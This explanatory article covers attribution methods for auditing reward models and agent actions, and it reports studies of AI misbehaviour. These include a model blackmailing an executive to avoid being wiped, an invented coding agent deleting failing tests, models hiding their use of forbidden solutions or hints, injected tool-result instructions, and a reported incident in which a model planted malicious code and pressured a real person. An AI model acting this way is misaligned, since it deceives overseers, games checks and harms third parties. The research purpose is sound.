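| Ranking by | Expert agrees with the full model | Removing the expert reverses the preference | Expert agrees with the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing weight | 77.9 | 8.3 | 64.2 |
| Score difference | 85.6 | 7.5 | 64.9 |
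| Contribution contrast | 93.4 | 7.9 | 78.9 |

The first column is almost bound to favour the contribution contrast, because an expert that contributes a lot to a margin pulls the full model towards its own preference. Only the middle column tests an intervention, and the three rankings hardly differ there. The researchers had also trained this model to concentrate its contribution contrasts in a few experts. When they trained it to concentrate the routing weights instead and ranked pairs by those weights, removing an expert reversed only 1.3% of preferences.

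The contribution contrast is still the right quantity for dividing a margin among experts, because the contributions add up exactly to the margin. The study provides weaker evidence that the contrast identifies the experts whose removal matters most. In 9 out of 10 cases, no single expert was decisive under any of the rankings.

### Explanations that survive an edit

An auditor can also explain a comparison in words and then test the explanation by editing the responses. Suppose the explanation for the battery example is that the reward model favours longer answers. Padding the shorter response should then raise its score, and trimming the longer one should lower its score. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write explanations that pass both tests. This explainer proposes several reasons for each pair, another language model makes the edits, and the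 reward model scores the results. The explainer then learns to favour the reasons that passed.

They tested the explainer on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, with three reasons per pair. These are the results for the reward model on which it did best, in per cent:

| Source of the explanation | Adding the behaviour raises the score | Removing it lowers the score | Both | Explanation predicts the preferred response |
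|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method with a fixed list of attributes | 27.4 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4o without special training | 45.6 | 43.5 | 35.6 | 74.6 |
| Trained explainer | 65.3 | 58.6 | 48.4 | 91.6 |

The last two columns show that the trained explainer's reasons correctly predicted which response the reward model scored higher 92% of the time, but fewer than half of them passed both editing tests. This gap matters to auditors because an explanation can describe a real difference between two responses without identifying what changed the score. However, a failed edit doesn't always mean the explanation is wrong, because it is hard to change one behaviour alone. For example, making a response friendlier usually makes it longer.

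He and colleagues also used the explanations to find weaknesses in a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. From 50 pairs it had scored, they identified six superficial behaviours that it seemed to reward, including padding, polished wording and repeating the user's details. They then trained the model on pairs in which the worse response showed one of these behaviours. Its accuracy on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement came from extra training rather than the explanations.

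### A wrong reward that trained a good policy

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) was the first study to apply attribution methods to learned reward functions. It argued that auditors should examine the reward because goals are often simpler than the behaviour that achieves them. For example, a passenger may know that a car is going to the airport without being able to predict each turn. Examining the reward can also reveal a problem before anyone trains or deploys a policy. However, the study also showed that an accurate explanation of the reward may reveal little about the policy.

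Michaud and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid world, where an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square in one of two corners. To tell whether the agent has reached the goal, the network should compare the goal's position before the move with the agent's position after it. But the gradient map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the image after the move. Since the agent covers the goal when it arrives, they guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal is visible and 1 otherwise. They confirmed this by deleting the goal from artificial images, which made the network output a value close to 1 even though the agent had not reached the goal.

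They then placed goals in both corners, so that one was always visible. The learned reward was now about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise. Nearly every output was wrong, yet agents trained on this reward did almost as well as those trained on the true one. They could still learn because reaching a goal earned more than not reaching one.

The Atari game Seaquest gave a similar result. The score display was the most important region for the learned reward, and removing it made the reward much noisier. An agent trained without the display still earned 540 points, compared with 712 for an agent trained with it. Michaud and colleagues concluded that existing attribution methods can show when a reward's output will change, but not how the change will affect a policy. Multiplying every reward by 10 changes all the outputs but not the best policy. A tiny change can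 alter the best policy completely if it reverses the order of the two best outcomes.

Tasks with many steps also allow more freedom to change the reward than a prompt with a single response. Developers can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor, without changing the best policy. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) searches for a simpler equivalent reward before drawing a map of it. In a grid world where such additions had made the reward hard to read, this recovered nearly the original reward, which was a single point at the goal.

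The gradient map had nevertheless revealed a real flaw. Michaud and colleagues point out that if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, the learned reward would lead the agent straight to it. The flaw had no effect in the environments they tested, but it could be serious in others.

### From a response back to its reward

Auditors of language models often start with a bad response and look for the part of training that caused it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, trace such responses to preference data. They first claim that if the policy produced a response, the reward model must have given it a high score. Explaining the score would then be enough to explain the response. A paragraph later they make the weaker claim that a high score makes a response more likely, so the data behind the score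 contribute indirectly to the response.

The weaker claim is right, but it doesn't justify the first one. Taking the formula for the best policy and comparing two responses to the same prompt gives

log[π(y₁) / π(y₂)] = log[π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β

The first term on the right comes from the starting model and the second comes from the reward margin. Suppose the starting model answers a medical question with a guess 90% of the time and suggests seeing a doctor 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the suggestion 1 point higher. If β is 1, the trained policy still guesses 77% of the time. An auditor who assumed that the guess had a high score would search the preference data for examples that rewarded guessing, even though the reward model scored guessing lower. If β is 0.2, the policy guesses only 6% of the time, so inferring a high score from a frequent answer is safer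 when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weak. Imperfect training makes that inference less reliable.

A second problem with the method is that it explains an absolute score as a weighted average of training margins. It looks for training pairs whose differences in internal features combine to match the features of the bad response. Anything the prompt adds equally to both responses' scores cancels from the margins but remains in the absolute score, so the training pairs can't account for that part of it.

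Some of what a reward model favours comes from the pretrained model it is built on, not from preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama initially leaned towards words about agency, such as achievement and independence, while those built on Gemma leaned towards words about relationships. Training on preferences reduced the gap, but in one type of reward model it remained large after more than 630,000 comparisons.

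To test their explanations, Liu and colleagues trained the reward model to forget the examples they had identified, then trained the policy further on the prompts that had produced bad responses. GPT-4 preferred the new responses 73% to 81% of the time. This shows that the whole procedure improves responses, but not that the chosen examples caused the bad ones, since more training on the same prompts might help whichever examples the reward model forgets. Comparing the results with a run in which the reward model forgets randomly chosen examples would separate the two effects.

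### How much of a reward model's preference reaches the policy?

In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) measured the same preference in a reward model and in the policy trained on it. They added feedback that rewarded an unusual style, such as a particular string of emoji, but only when a document in the prompt contained a rare marker. The marker raised the reward model's score for a response in that style by 0.48 points on one dataset and 0.53 on another. In the trained policy, it raised the log-probability of the style by only 0.08 and 0.12, so the style became about 8% and 13% more likely.

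Chen and colleagues describe this as a lossy process in which 17% to 23% of the reward model's preference survives. The effect's direction is informative, but the percentage is not a meaningful measure of how much survives, because it divides a log-probability by a reward score. The formula above divides the margin by β, so a different β would change the percentage even if training were perfect. The 0.48 also compares scores for two different prompts. Any part of it that applied to all responses to a marked document would cancel during policy training, although the researchers balanced the feedback to limit this.

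The effect also varied between training runs. On the first dataset, a test that wrongly flagged at most 10% of the policies trained without the documents detected 67% of those trained with them. An auditor who found the preference in the reward model would therefore have had good reason to look for it in the policy, but could not have assumed it would be noticeable there.

A policy can also acquire a habit that the reward model doesn't favour. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studied a policy whose responses were better when they contained the keyword "AI". Four independent reward models scored responses with the keyword lower on average when the content was otherwise similar. But using these models to pick the best of several responses from the policy still made the keyword more common, because the responses that contained it were better in other ways. An auditor could have an attribution that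 correctly shows the keyword lowers the score, and still be wrong to predict that the policy will use it less.

Other behaviour never appears in the reward model's input. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave a language model maths problems along with a book that contained the solutions, and told it not to use them. Replacing the relevant solution with an unrelated one lowered the model's accuracy by 18.1 percentage points, so it had been using the book. Its written reasoning rarely mentioned this. The reward model gave correct answers high scores, but lower ones if they mentioned using the book. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 responses raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that mentioned using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

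Explaining the reward model's scores would reveal the incentive to hide the use of the book. But only a test on the policy can show whether a particular answer depended on the book, because the reward model sees only the text and gives identical texts the same score however the policy produced them. The tests also show that stronger selection doesn't always increase the hidden behaviour. In the maths task, the accuracy that depended on the solution fell slightly, from 18.8 to 15.0 points. In a second task, where the model was told to avoid gender stereotypes about professions, the corresponding gap grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points.

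Repairing a reward model can also change the policy in unexpected ways. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) shows that penalising one superficial trait can push the policy towards others that tend to occur with it. In its language-model example, the responses' confidence changed only after the researchers added a penalty. The researchers recommend testing a repair on the outputs of at least two policies and tracking length, confidence and flattery together. *BiasReducer* (2026) offers a suitable design for such a test. It trains the same language model twice, once with the original reward head and once with an edited one, keeping the prompts, starting point, KL penalty and training schedule the same. Any consistent difference between the two policies must then come from the edit.

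An auditor with access to both the starting model and the trained policy can also explain what training changed without using the reward model. The natural quantity to explain is log[π(y) / π₀(y)], the change in a response's log-probability. For a perfectly trained policy, β times the difference in this quantity between two responses equals their reward margin. If the two values differ, the policy has learned something other than what the reward model's scores imply.

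In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes inside a small language model trained on maths problems, with rewards based on checking answers rather than on a preference model. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the model's activity before, during and after training, so that each feature kept its meaning throughout. The features that grew most were mainly about layout, such as line breaks, new steps and the symbols around formulas. Training raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 17.5%, but changed the share that were correct in any format much less. Artificially strengthening the same features in the untrained model raised the first share to 19.2%, slightly more than training did.

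Much of the early improvement therefore came from writing answers in a format the grader could read. Longer training did improve the mathematics, raising the share of correct answers, whatever their format, from 30.0% to 40.8%. An auditor who explained only the reward would have seen that correct answers score well, and could easily have credited the whole improvement to better reasoning.

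## What is the decision when a language model writes its action token by token?

A reward model scores a language model's response as a whole, so the last section could treat the response as a single action. But the language model writes the response one token at a time. Suppose an airline's customer-service agent cancels a booking with the tool call `cancel_reservation(reservation_id="3RK2T9")`, a command that a program outside the model carries out. The command is perhaps a dozen tokens long. At each step, the model computes new logits, picks a token, and adds that token to the text it reads at the next step. The token "cancel" is therefore an output at one step and part of the input at every later step.

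If x is everything the model read before the call and y₁ to y_T are the call's tokens, the probability of the call is

p(y₁ … y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_{T−1})

The decision to cancel a reservation is spread across several tokens. An early token may determine whether the agent calls a tool or replies to the customer, a later one may select the tool, and several others may specify the reservation number. The remaining tokens are mostly punctuation and word endings that follow almost automatically.

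Sometimes a single token determines the decision. To find the first wrong token in an agent's run, Tan and colleagues had four language models propose candidates, and people checked the cases where at least two models agreed. The proposals usually fell within three tokens of each other, so the mistake was fairly easy to locate. But few of the failures could be reduced to a clear choice between two tokens. In the other cases, an auditor has to explain something larger, which involves more choices.

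### Five choices behind one explanation

Nguyen lists these choices in what he calls an attribution contract. Their initials spell SCOPE:

- **Score:** the number to divide, such as a logit or a log-probability.
- **Conditioning:** what stays fixed while the method varies the rest of the input.
- **Output:** the token, call or passage to explain.
- **Process:** how the model generates text.
- **Eligible features:** the parts of the input that can receive credit.

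Nguyen's comparison of logits, log-probabilities and probabilities, described earlier, varied only the score, but the other choices also affect the explanation. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and someone asks why it wrote "noir". If all the earlier tokens are eligible for credit, most of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. Most of the credit goes to "black" if the French words are held fixed and only the prompt is eligible.

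The model still reads a token that is held fixed, but integrated gradients leaves the token in place along the whole path from the reference input, and a perturbation method never removes it. An auditor can also fix decisions inside the network. In Nguyen's mixture-of-experts model, using the sub-networks selected for the real input along the whole path, instead of letting the selection change, reduced the median error in the credits' total from 47% to 17%.

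The generation process matters because some language models don't write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a masked or noisy sequence and refines it over many rounds, so there is no next token to explain. If it completes "The capital of France is", an auditor could attribute the answer to rounds instead of words and find which round fixed the answer as "Paris".

Any test of an explanation has to use the same choices as the explanation. Nguyen's rule is to alter only the eligible features, hold the fixed ones constant, and measure the same score for the original output. Letting the model write a new response would test a different explanation.

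### When the agent's own words take the credit

Nguyen measured how much credit a model's own words receive when they are allowed to receive any. On his 120 short questions, the tokens the model had already written received 29% of the credit, measured by the absolute values of the scores. The question received 25%, and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) received 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to the marker at the start of the text. The answers were short, so a few of the model's own words together received more credit than the question.

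These figures correctly show which tokens helped to predict the next one. Nguyen's "self-attribution fallacy" is to read them as a measure of the prompt's influence. Suppose a model's summary of a report contains an invented fact. A map for the invented words gives most of the credit to the summary's preceding words and little to the report. A developer might conclude that the report had nothing to do with the error, and change how the model picks its tokens. An explanation that assigns credit only within the report could instead point to a sentence that the model had misread.

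When Nguyen held the model's earlier tokens fixed, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed too. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and their top fives shared 56% of their tokens. The order changed because the method now computed every gradient with the partial answer fully in place, instead of fading it in along with the prompt. Just deleting the model's own tokens from the old ranking would have left the prompt tokens in the same order. These results come from short answers by one small model, so the shares could be quite different for an agent with a history of thousands of tokens.

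Fixing the agent's words can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the airline agent first writes a plan, "This booking qualifies, so I'll cancel it", and then makes the call. The airline's policy allows free cancellation within 24 hours. With the policy in its prompt, the agent writes this plan 60% of the time, and without it only 5% of the time. Once it has written the plan, it makes the call with a probability of 0.98 if the policy is there and 0.97 if it isn't. Without the plan, it makes the call 2% of the time. The effect of the policy then depends on what the auditor does with the plan:

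| Explained quantity | With the policy | Without the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the call, with the plan fixed | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Probability of this plan followed by the call | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Probability of the call, whatever plan the agent writes | 0.60 | 0.07 |

In the first row, the policy gets almost no credit, although the agent would rarely have cancelled without it. The policy affects the action through the plan, so holding the plan fixed removes that effect. An auditor can correct this by counting the plan as part of the output, as in the second row. The third row requires averaging over the many plans the agent might have written, so it explains how often the agent takes that action rather than the single action.

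### Passing the credit back

Another option is to credit the agent's own words, then pass that credit back to the text they came from. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) attribute each generated token or sentence to everything before it, set negative scores to zero, and scale the rest to add up to 1. They then redistribute each generated piece's share to its own sources until all the credit is in the prompt.

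Suppose the cancellation call gets 80% of its credit from the plan and 20% from the customer's message, and the plan gets 90% from the policy and 10% from the message. The policy then receives 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the credit for the call, and the message receives 20% + 8% = 28%. For longer chains, if a matrix A holds all the direct shares, the total shares are

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct influence, the second covers influence through one intermediate piece, and so on.

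The tests of this method used maths problems padded with irrelevant sentences. A good explanation should spread credit fairly evenly over the relevant sentences, and passing the credit back improved this in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. It also beat the ordinary approach in all 80 of the main tests that removed the highest-ranked sentences and measured how quickly the output became unlikely.

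Setting negative scores to zero is a serious restriction for a safety audit, though. A rule such as "never cancel without asking" makes an unconfirmed cancellation less likely, so it would score zero, but an auditor of such a cancellation may want to know how much the rule reduced its likelihood. Walker and Ewetz kept the restriction because negative scores become unstable when the method passes them along a chain.

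Agents lengthen the chain because they call tools and summarise the results over many turns. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". An ordinary attribution gave the highest score to the message just before it, which confirmed that the booking had been cancelled and didn't mention insurance. The claim was based on an insurance entry in a much earlier tool result and the health reason the customer had given, which the agent had combined four turns before. The paper calls this failure "provenance collapse".

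Their remedy is to repeat the attribution. The method picks up to three earlier turns that best explain the statement, then does the same for each of those turns that the agent wrote. From a tool result, it goes back to the call that requested it. It stops when it reaches the user's messages or the system prompt. On customer-service conversations, this raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87%, averaged over two attention-based scoring methods and four models. Naming more turns would raise that share anyway, but a measure that also penalises wrong links rose by 23 to 44 percentage points. Language models produced the reference answers, with some human checking, so the results measure agreement with a careful reading of the conversation and don't establish which turns influenced the agent.

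### The probability of a whole action

An auditor can explain a call or a sentence as a unit by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, or adding their logarithms. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to trace a statement back to the documents a model was given. It removes random sets of sentences from the documents and measures how likely the model still is to write the same statement, with the response up to that point held fixed. It then fits a linear model that predicts the statement's log-odds based on which sentences are present, and uses each sentence's weight as its score. A statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so the method pushes most weights to zero, which keeps the number of runs low. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough.

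Removing random sets of sentences has an advantage over removing them one at a time, because a set sometimes includes every copy of a repeated fact. If the reservation number appears both in the customer's message and in a tool result, removing only one leaves the agent with the other, so neither sentence gets much credit.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "source". Contributive attribution, which their method performs, finds the text that caused the model to write a statement. Corroborative attribution finds text that supports the statement. If a model misreads a sentence, that sentence contributes to the resulting error but doesn't support it.

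Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, apply the probability of a whole output to agents in order to explain actions that raise no error but may still be wrong. In their opening example, a customer asks about a delayed parcel and the agent immediately issues a refund. The customer may be pleased, and a tool that looks for failures would find none. The explanation is a stored memory that refunds had earned high ratings.

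Their method, agentic attribution, divides the history into components, such as a user message, a thought, a tool result or a retrieved memory. It reveals them to the model in order and records the log-probability of the action after each one:

gainᵢ = log p(action | components 1 to i) − log p(action | components 1 to i − 1)

If the log-probability of the refund is −9 after the customer's question and −3 after the memory, the memory scores 6. The method then scores each sentence in the highest-scoring components. A sentence scores well if removing it makes the action less likely and the action is still likely when the model is given only that sentence.

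Like Shapley values, the gains add up to the total change in log-probability, but they use only one order of arrival. If two components contain the same information, the earlier one gets the credit. The early measurements are also somewhat artificial because they record how likely the model would be to issue the refund immediately, at points where it would normally write something else first. A gain may therefore partly reflect that the conversation has reached the stage where a tool call is due.

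The evidence for the method comes from eight trajectories, seven that Qian and colleagues designed for the study and one from a public benchmark. The refund case is not among them. Some results would be useful to an auditor. In one case, an agent failed to find a report online, claimed to have used "alternative sources", and wrote a training manual. The highest score went to the user's request, which had described the report's findings, so the claim was probably false. In another, a fitness coach recommended gentle exercises to a user with a knee injury. The highest score went to the coach's earlier reply about the injury instead of the message in which the user reported it, which is another example of the method crediting the agent's own words.

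Five people marked the sentences they thought most likely influenced each action, and the study kept only those that all five marked. The method's top sentence was among them 94% of the time, compared with 81% for both ContextCite and removing one sentence at a time. The gap is probably only two sentences out of sixteen.

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test with less encouraging results. Language models, with human review, labelled the main cause of the agent's behaviour in about 1,350 trajectories. Revealing the history step by step ranked the labelled component first for 62% of actions that served the user's task, 34% of unsafe actions and 15% of refusals. Removing one component at a time did worse on the ordinary actions, at 37%, but reached about 60% in two of the three sets of unsafe actions. A method that works well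 on an agent's ordinary actions may therefore be a poor choice for investigating its harmful ones. Removal may do worse on ordinary actions because agents often restate a user's request in their own words, so removing the original has little effect. An instruction that an attacker has hidden in a tool result may have no such copy.

Qian and colleagues suggest replacing the log-probability with a reward model's score for how appropriate the action is, though they don't test this. In the refund case, the memory makes the refund more likely but gives no good reason for it, so a sound reward model should give the memory little or no credit. An auditor who relied on that score could miss what drove the agent.

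### Two questions about one cancellation

The log-probability of a whole call also adds together decisions that can change it by very different amounts. A model that had never seen the reservation number 3RK2T9 would have to guess six characters, each one of 36 letters and digits, from about 2.2 billion possibilities. Removing the customer's message that contains the number could therefore lower the call's log-probability by 21.5. If removing the airline's cancellation policy lowered the probability of choosing the cancellation tool from 0.9 to 0.1, the log-probability would fall by only 2.2. The customer's message would rank far above the policy, even if the auditor wanted to know why the agent had cancelled anything.

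*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the auditor's question part of the input. The reservation number above comes from one of the paper's examples. If the auditor asks where the number came from, the answer is the message early in the conversation in which the customer gave it. A question about the policy behind the call has a different answer, a clause that requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit "yes" before it changes a booking. The agent did ask, and the customer agreed. Both answers concern the same call and history, and neither is the main cause.

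The A³Bench benchmark has 1,396 questions of four kinds: which policy governed an action, where one of its values came from, how an earlier failure led to it, and what led to an unsafe action. Each question has one labelled source, but even questions this precise can have more than one reasonable answer. When two reviewers checked the labels, at least one of them flagged 17.6% of the questions, in every case because another source was also plausible.

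The method uses the auditor's question to choose a contrast action, which is an alternative to the agent's actual call. If the auditor asks where the reservation number came from, the alternative is an action that doesn't commit to that number. If the auditor asks about policy, the alternative is to put off the call and keep working through the policy's requirements. A small open-weight model reads the history, followed by a multiple-choice question that offers the actual call and the alternative as options A and B. The method explains the logit of the label for the actual call minus the logit of the other label, averaged over both orders of the options. It scores each token in the history by the size of this margin's gradient for that token, and gives extra weight to tokens whose meaning is close to the words of the auditor's question.

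Liu and colleagues tested whether the question makes a difference by changing it while keeping the history and the action the same. They measured the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of the correct source, which averages scores of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. They ran two tests on 40 trajectories each, one with pairs of questions of different kinds and the other with pairs about two values in the same call.

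| Question given to the method | Different kinds of question | Different values in one call |
|---|---|---|
| The right question | 0.671 | 0.515 |
| A vague question | 0.510 | 0.228 |
| The other question in the pair | 0.355 | 0.180 |
| The other question, scored against its own source | 0.695 | 0.506 |

The vague question in the first test had the form "Which visible step is the source of the target action?" It did better than the wrong question but clearly worse than the right one. The last row shows that the wrong question led the method to a different source, which was usually a good answer to that question, rather than simply confusing the method. The first three rows stayed in the same order when the method used only the contrast or only the match with the question's words, so word matching alone doesn't explain the result.

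On the main test set, the new method reached an MRR of 0.57 to 0.69 with three small models. ContextCite reached 0.49 to 0.54, and revealing the history step by step reached 0.23 to 0.44. But those methods weren't given the question, so the comparison mostly shows that having the question helps. With one of the small models, removing one step at a time scored 0.564, almost as high as the new method's 0.571.

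A system that combined the three small models found the right source for 64% of the questions, compared with 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much larger model that read the whole history. The system was better at identifying the governing policy (86% against Claude's 54%) but worse at finding the origin of a value (37% against 68%). Most of its errors on origins came from choosing a later mention of the value. In one case, the agent had found a customer's postcode in an old order and used it to update another order before changing the customer's account. The system named the order update as the source, instead of the old order. This is a significant weakness, because an auditor tracing a wrong value needs to know where it entered.

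Liu and colleagues designed the method for agents whose models are available only through an API, where an auditor can't compute gradients. The small models stand in for the acting model and trace what the visible history supports. The researchers point out that this doesn't establish what happened inside the acting model. One of their results illustrates the difference. When the acting model was Qwen3.5-9B, two Granite models were much worse than it at reproducing its actions but better at ranking the labelled sources. If the labels recorded what had driven Qwen3.5-9B, its own gradients should probably have ranked the sources better.

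In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' terms, such a trace is closer to corroboration than to contribution. An agent may have learned in training to ask for confirmation before every cancellation, and would do so even without a clause in its prompt requiring it. The trace would still cite the clause, because it is the visible rule that fits the action. To find out whether the clause affected the action, an auditor would have to remove it and see what the acting model does.

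## Should an audit explain one action or how often the agent acts that way?

Removing a clause from an agent's prompt and running the agent once proves little, because the same prompt can lead to a cancellation in one run and a question to the customer in the next. This happens because a language model usually draws its tokens at random from the probabilities it computes. The auditor can explain either the logged run or how often runs from the same starting point end in the same kind of action.

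### Three probabilities for one run

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to make a program's tests pass and mentions a deadline that night. The agent writes that there is no time to fix the bug before the deadline, and deletes the failing test. Let x be the prompt, r the agent's written reasoning, and A the kind of action, which is deleting a test by any command. An auditor could explain three probabilities:

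- p(text | x), the probability of the exact reasoning and command in the log
- p(A | x, r), the probability of deleting a test, given the reasoning in the log
- p(A | x) = Σ p(r | x) p(A | x, r), the rate of deletion over fresh runs, where the sum covers all the reasoning the agent might have written

In this invented case, the agent reasons in one of three ways, and the sentence about the deadline changes how often it uses each.

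| Reasoning | With the deadline sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| There is no time before the deadline | 40% | 1% |
| The test is out of date | 20% | 59% |
| The bug needs fixing | 40% | 40% |

The first two lead to a deletion 95% of the time and the third never does. If the logged wording is one of a thousand equally likely ways to express the first kind of reasoning, the three probabilities are:

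| Explained quantity | With the deadline sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the exact text | 0.00038 | 0.0000095 |
| Probability of deletion, given the logged reasoning | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Rate of deletion over fresh runs | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The deadline makes the logged text 40 times as likely, so it gets a credit of 3.7 for the text's log-probability. It gets no credit for the rate of test deletion, because without it the agent deletes just as many tests and gives a different reason. A developer who read the first row and stopped mentioning deadlines would therefore not reduce the deletions.

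Some features have opposite effects on the probability of the logged text and the rate of deletion. Suppose a note in the code says that many tests are out of date, and the note changes the three shares from 40%, 20% and 40% to 20%, 60% and 20%. The logged text becomes half as likely, but the rate of deletion rises from 57% to 76%.

Explaining the second probability can also fail to reveal a cause that explaining the third would reveal, as in the airline example. Methods that explain one logged action, such as agentic attribution, do not measure how often the agent acts that way.

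### Resampling the reasoning

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single chain of written reasoning isn't enough to find out what caused a decision, because the model could have written many others. The paper uses a fictional scenario in which a language model handles a company's email. The model learns that an executive will wipe it at 5 pm and that the same executive is having an affair. In some runs the model blackmails the executive, and its reasoning may include sentences that seem to state a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

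The researchers tested this on four reasoning models, with 20 blackmail runs from each:

1. They cut the reasoning just before a sentence and let the model continue from there 100 times.
2. They sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.
3. They used the KL divergence to compare the outcomes when the sentence was present with the outcomes when a sentence with a different meaning replaced it.

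Models often return to a removed idea later in their reasoning, which hides the effect of removing it. The researchers therefore kept resampling until they had runs in which the idea never reappeared, and repeated the comparison using only those runs.

Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four interventions, fewer than for any other kind of sentence. They changed the outcome only slightly, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003, which is a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points in an evenly balanced yes-or-no decision. Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects. Before the correction for repeated ideas, every kind of sentence had looked about equally important.

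The result applies to the sentences the model wrote, not to the threat of shutdown, which was still in the emails in every resampled run. A model could respond to the threat without writing about it. To test the threat's effect, an auditor would have to remove it from the emails and compare the rates of blackmail. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and don't treat it as definitive evidence about self-preservation.

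They also found that the source of the replacement text matters. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern and sentences taken from other models had little effect on the rate of blackmail, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. An auditor who edits an agent's reasoning by hand could therefore conclude too easily that the reasoning doesn't matter.

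**Some influences don't show in any single run.** In another experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. The researchers changed only the name on each résumé, to suggest a different gender and ethnicity, and ran the model 500 times on each version. Models almost never mention gender or ethnic bias in their reasoning, so the log of one rejection might contain only a remark that the candidate was overqualified.

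Across runs, sentences that were more common for Black women than for White men tended to make an interview more likely, although the correlation was weak (0.25). On average, 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision came through differences in which sentences appeared. This indirect effect was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

However, counting which sentences accompany a decision isn't enough to show which ones influence it. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" accompanied a rejection 99% of the time, but its causal effect was tiny because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

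A hint can also influence an answer through the reasoning without being mentioned there. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and chose 40 cases where the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied longer and longer portions of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence.

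### Comparing stated reasons with repeated choices

Repeated choices can also show what usually drives a model's decisions, which an auditor can compare with the reasons the model gives. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had language models choose between two options described by four attributes. In the medical version, two drugs each had a low, medium or high rating for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each drug was better than the other in at least one respect. The model chose a drug and named the attribute that had mattered most.

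They used four families of models, each with and without extended reasoning, on three themes. For each combination, they collected 4,800 choices on 400 problems and fitted a logistic regression:

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f

Here d_f is A's rating minus B's on attribute f, and β_f is the weight that best fits the choices. The product β_f d_f is the attribute's contribution to the log-odds, so the regression explains how often the agent makes a given choice. The revealed driver is the attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice.

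On new problems, the regression predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, so the choices followed a fairly stable pattern. The attribute a model named matched the revealed driver only 61.0% of the time. Asking the model separately to score each attribute gave about the same match rate, 61.3%.

The 61% probably makes the stated reasons look worse than they were. When the regression predicts the wrong option, its revealed driver supports that option, while the model usually names an attribute that favours its actual choice. The two can almost never match in these cases, which limits agreement to about 80%. Many of the other mismatches occurred when the top two attributes contributed almost equally. When Freedman and Toni defined the driver by the model's actual choice, the stated attribute differed from it in 42.0% of cases in the quarter where the top two contributions were closest, but only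 11.0% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

In 314 cases where the revealed driver differed from the attribute the model had named, removing only the revealed driver changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for removing only the named attribute. The revealed driver was therefore the better guide, though the named attribute had some relevance too. Some of these changes may have been random, because in a separate test, two answers to the same problem differed about 27% of the time when only the order of presentation changed or the model answered again.

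The regression describes a tendency across many problems, so it can be wrong about an individual choice. A model that usually gives safety the most weight may have chosen one drug for its efficacy, and an auditor using the regression would still attribute the choice to safety if safety's usual contribution was larger. Real decisions also rarely have four neatly graded attributes.

### An attack that the model called harmful

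The difference between a model's stated judgement and its conduct became a practical problem for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, it gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with access to the real internet. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone unconnected to the exercise, and used fake accounts to pressure that person. No real-world harm resulted. During the attack, the model referred to real people as simulated characters.

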